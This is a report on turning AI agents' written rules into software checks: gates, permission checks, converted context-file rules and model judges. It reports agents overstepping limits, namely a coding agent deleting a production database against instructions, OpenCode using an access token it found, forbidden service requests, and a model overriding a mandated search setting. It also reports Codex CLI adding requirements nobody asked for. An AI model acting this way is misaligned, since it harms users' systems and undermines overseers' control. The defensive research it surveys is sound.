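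In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Access controls on the database could have prevented this.

### Settings the model can't change

Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts* (2026) describes an agent with a search tool. The developers were testing how the number of search results affected the agent, so every search had to request exactly the number they had chosen. They wrote in the prompt that the agent "MUST" request nine results, but GPT-4o-mini did so in only 68.4% of 1,135 calls.

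The developers suspected that the model was trying to improve a setting whose purpose it could recognise, so they replaced the setting with a meaningless code:

1. The prompt tells the agent to send each query with the code "dinosaur", without explaining it.
2. The search service looks up "dinosaur" in a table.
3. The service searches with the settings listed there: nine results, a threshold of 0.3 and vector search, which compares texts by meaning.

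A second code, "caterpillar", could stand for 18 results, a threshold of 0.2 and a different search mode. With the code, adherence was 100% over 1,135 calls, which rules out an error rate above about 0.3%.

An agent could still send "caterpillar" by mistake and get the wrong settings, although the service could reject a code that isn't in the table. The software guarantees only that "dinosaur" always produces the same search. Microsoft recommends not giving the agent the parameter where possible, so that it can't choose a wrong value. The developers never tried a meaningful code such as "top-k=9", so their explanation for the improvement remains untested.

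Fixed settings can also protect the depth of an agent's work. In Dabas and colleagues' tests, for example, irrelevant memories led agents to choose a quicker validation over the most thorough one. If the harness always runs the most thorough validation, memories can't affect that choice.

### Checking an action before it happens

Some permission checks have to consider the details of a request. For example, an airline's agent should cancel some bookings but refuse to cancel others. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested such checks on 50 simulated airline tasks. The booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy prohibited it. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

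The researchers added four checks. One checked the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken before allowing a cancellation. When a check refused a request, the agent received the reason and could try something else. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat with new random seeds. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. The checks added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules.

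Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the cancellation check, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Only 5% of the refusals from another of the four checks were correct. Developers therefore need to measure how much legitimate work each check blocks.

An agent can finish about as many tasks even when some of its actions are blocked. *LeanGuard* (2026) tested agents running on five Qwen models. Without checks, they made at least 33 calls that the policy prohibited. With checks they made none, and task success didn't change significantly as long as a refusal included the broken rule and a hint.

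When a check malfunctions, LeanGuard blocks the action, whereas Reddy and colleagues' system allows it so that faulty software doesn't stop legitimate work. Blocking is the safer choice for deletions and payments.

### Turning written rules into checks

Many developers have already written their rules in context files. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that converts these rules into checks. A language model extracts each rule and rewrites it to include its headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" applies only to the backend. The type of check depends on the rule:

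- For a rule about commands, a small program intercepts the command and can stop it from running.
- For a rule about code, a program searches the code for the prohibited pattern.
- For a rule about a project's structure, a program examines where files are and which ones use which others.
- For a rule that needs judgement, a model reviews the change and can only issue a warning.

In the test, GPT-5.2 tried to fix 300 real bugs from 12 Python projects. All three versions of the agent had the rules file in context. One received no feedback, one received comments from a model critic, and one received results from ContextCov's checks. The last two had up to five rounds of corrections.

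| Feedback | Final changes with no detected violation | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Model critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

With ContextCov, 35 of the 300 final changes still broke a rule, and all the broken rules were about code. The command checks can stop a command, but the code checks only report a problem and leave the model to fix it. In 29 tasks the agent used all five rounds. A harness could reject any change with a detected violation, but some tasks would then remain unfinished.

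The checks also missed or misread some rules. Of the 788 checks, 93 relied on judgement and could only issue warnings. Human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of a sample of 384 reported violations, so about one in six was a false alarm. The system is designed to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm", a rule about which program should install software packages, as a ban on alternatives throughout the project.

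The 88.3% measures compliance with the generated checks, which may differ from the written rules. The agent also received feedback from the same checks that later scored its work, which favours ContextCov. The rules files were also artificial, because Sharma had a model write them from the projects' existing guides and settings.

The critic's result is also doubtful because the paper gives the same figures, 151 clean changes and an average of 1.01 violations, for ContextCov's checks of the critic-guided work and for the critic's own verdicts on it. One set may be a copying error, so the 50.3% is poor evidence that criticism from a model makes compliance worse.

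Some products let developers block actions without writing code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) compared security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how exact the match had to be. A control can block the command `npm publish`, which releases a software package, but it can't enforce "run npm publish only when cutting a release" because it can't detect whether a release is under way. Enforcing "never commit secrets" requires a scanner that reads the files.

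Developers could enforce some of the remaining 84% to 96% of these rules with extra code. But the file doesn't show which rules software enforces and which depend on the model.

### A rules file and a gate

Dhuri registered hypotheses and analysis code in October 2026, then tested one 278-word rules file on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The results, published in November, showed that the agents wrote no bugs for the file to prevent.

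The file did affect the work of one agent, Codex CLI, which passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without it and 67.7% with it. One rule required an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, for any operation a client might retry. Another required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI began requiring keys in places the task hadn't mentioned, and some hidden tests failed because they didn't send one.

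The other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI passed every test with a neutral file of similar length, so the rules probably caused the drop. But its score fell in only six of 12 small projects, with one run per project. Its reading of the rule was also defensible, since the rules file included an instruction to resolve ambiguity strictly.

Three of the agents also faced situations that might lead them to make a forbidden request to a simulated service. A gate, a program between the agent and the service, compared each request with a list of forbidden ones. Agents made forbidden requests in five of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests, which were on its list, so the result shows that it worked as designed. It wouldn't have prevented Codex CLI's mistake, which involved no forbidden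 request.

The experiment was mainly meant to test whether the rules file alone would stop agents from making such requests. A script error prevented that comparison by putting every run with the rules file or with no file behind the gate. The 45 runs with the neutral file had no gate, and in seven of them a request of the forbidden kind reached the service. Each file condition also had only 15 runs in each situation, too few for a verdict under Dhuri's own rules.

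OpenCode's behaviour hints that the file had some influence. In all five runs of one test without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. In five runs with the file, no found token reached the service, though the gate blocked one attempt.

### Limits that a program can check

A program can enforce a limit if the information it needs is in a request, a file or a log. The table shows how fully a program can enforce some common requirements.

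| Requirement | What a program can check | What it can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The word count | Whether a short answer leaves out something important |
| Format | Whether the required fields are present and valid | Whether their contents are true |
| Recipients | Whether each address is on an approved list | Whether a colleague needs the information |
| Spending | The price and the total so far | Whether the purchase is worthwhile |
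| Depth | Which searches and tests the agent ran | Whether they were sufficient |
| Tone | Banned phrases or exclamation marks | Whether the reply is warm or condescending |

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) groups rules by the information needed to check them. Checking a limit of $100 per purchase requires only the current request, but checking a limit of $100 per week also requires a dated record of earlier purchases. These checks don't cover rules about the meaning of free text.

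In a hand-checked sample, Voria and colleagues found that only 27.7% of the instructions in context files were suitable for checking against an agent's finished files. A harness that logs commands can also check instructions such as "run the linter" (a tool that looks for coding errors), which leave no trace in the finished files.

Checking that an agent has done enough is harder. A harness can require tests before the agent finishes, but Codex CLI's own tests passed even when it failed most of Dhuri's. Tests that the agent didn't write are better evidence, though they cover only what their author thought to test.

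*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' corrections by how software can check them. A program checks simple rules, a model judges rules that need interpretation, and clear rules with no reliable check remain as advice. In a test with six models and 29 requirements, agents met 54.0% of the requirements when the relevant rules were in the context and 70.1% when the system also checked their work.

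### What a model judge adds

Checking for warmth or condescension automatically takes a model judge, and such judges are more reliable on some qualities than on others.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared three model judges with 151 human raters. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while the humans' ratings correlated at 0.44. People evidently didn't find every long answer wordy. A model judge that rates whether an answer is too detailed may therefore provide little information beyond a word count.

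Judges and humans agreed fairly well on how guarded a model was (0.63) but much less on its deference (0.25), which included staying within the request and withholding judgement. Agreement on deference was low partly because the humans' own ratings of it weren't very reliable. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.171 between a judge's ratings of outreach messages and the average human ratings.

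Concrete questions work better than general ones. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests software specifications against yes-or-no criteria. Its model judge agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (89.6%). A developer could replace "Is this reply considerate?" with "Does it acknowledge the delay?" and "Does it explain something the customer already knows?" A reply could still pass both checks and sound condescending.

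An LLM judge can score replies consistently and still be inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes earlier research in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that matched human ratings poorly. Developers need to compare a judge's scores with human ratings on the kind of replies the agent will write.

Even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are condescending, and that the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 40 condescending replies and 95 acceptable ones, and miss the other 10 condescending replies. That may be good enough for requesting a rewrite, which takes little effort, but it would be a poor way to control payments.
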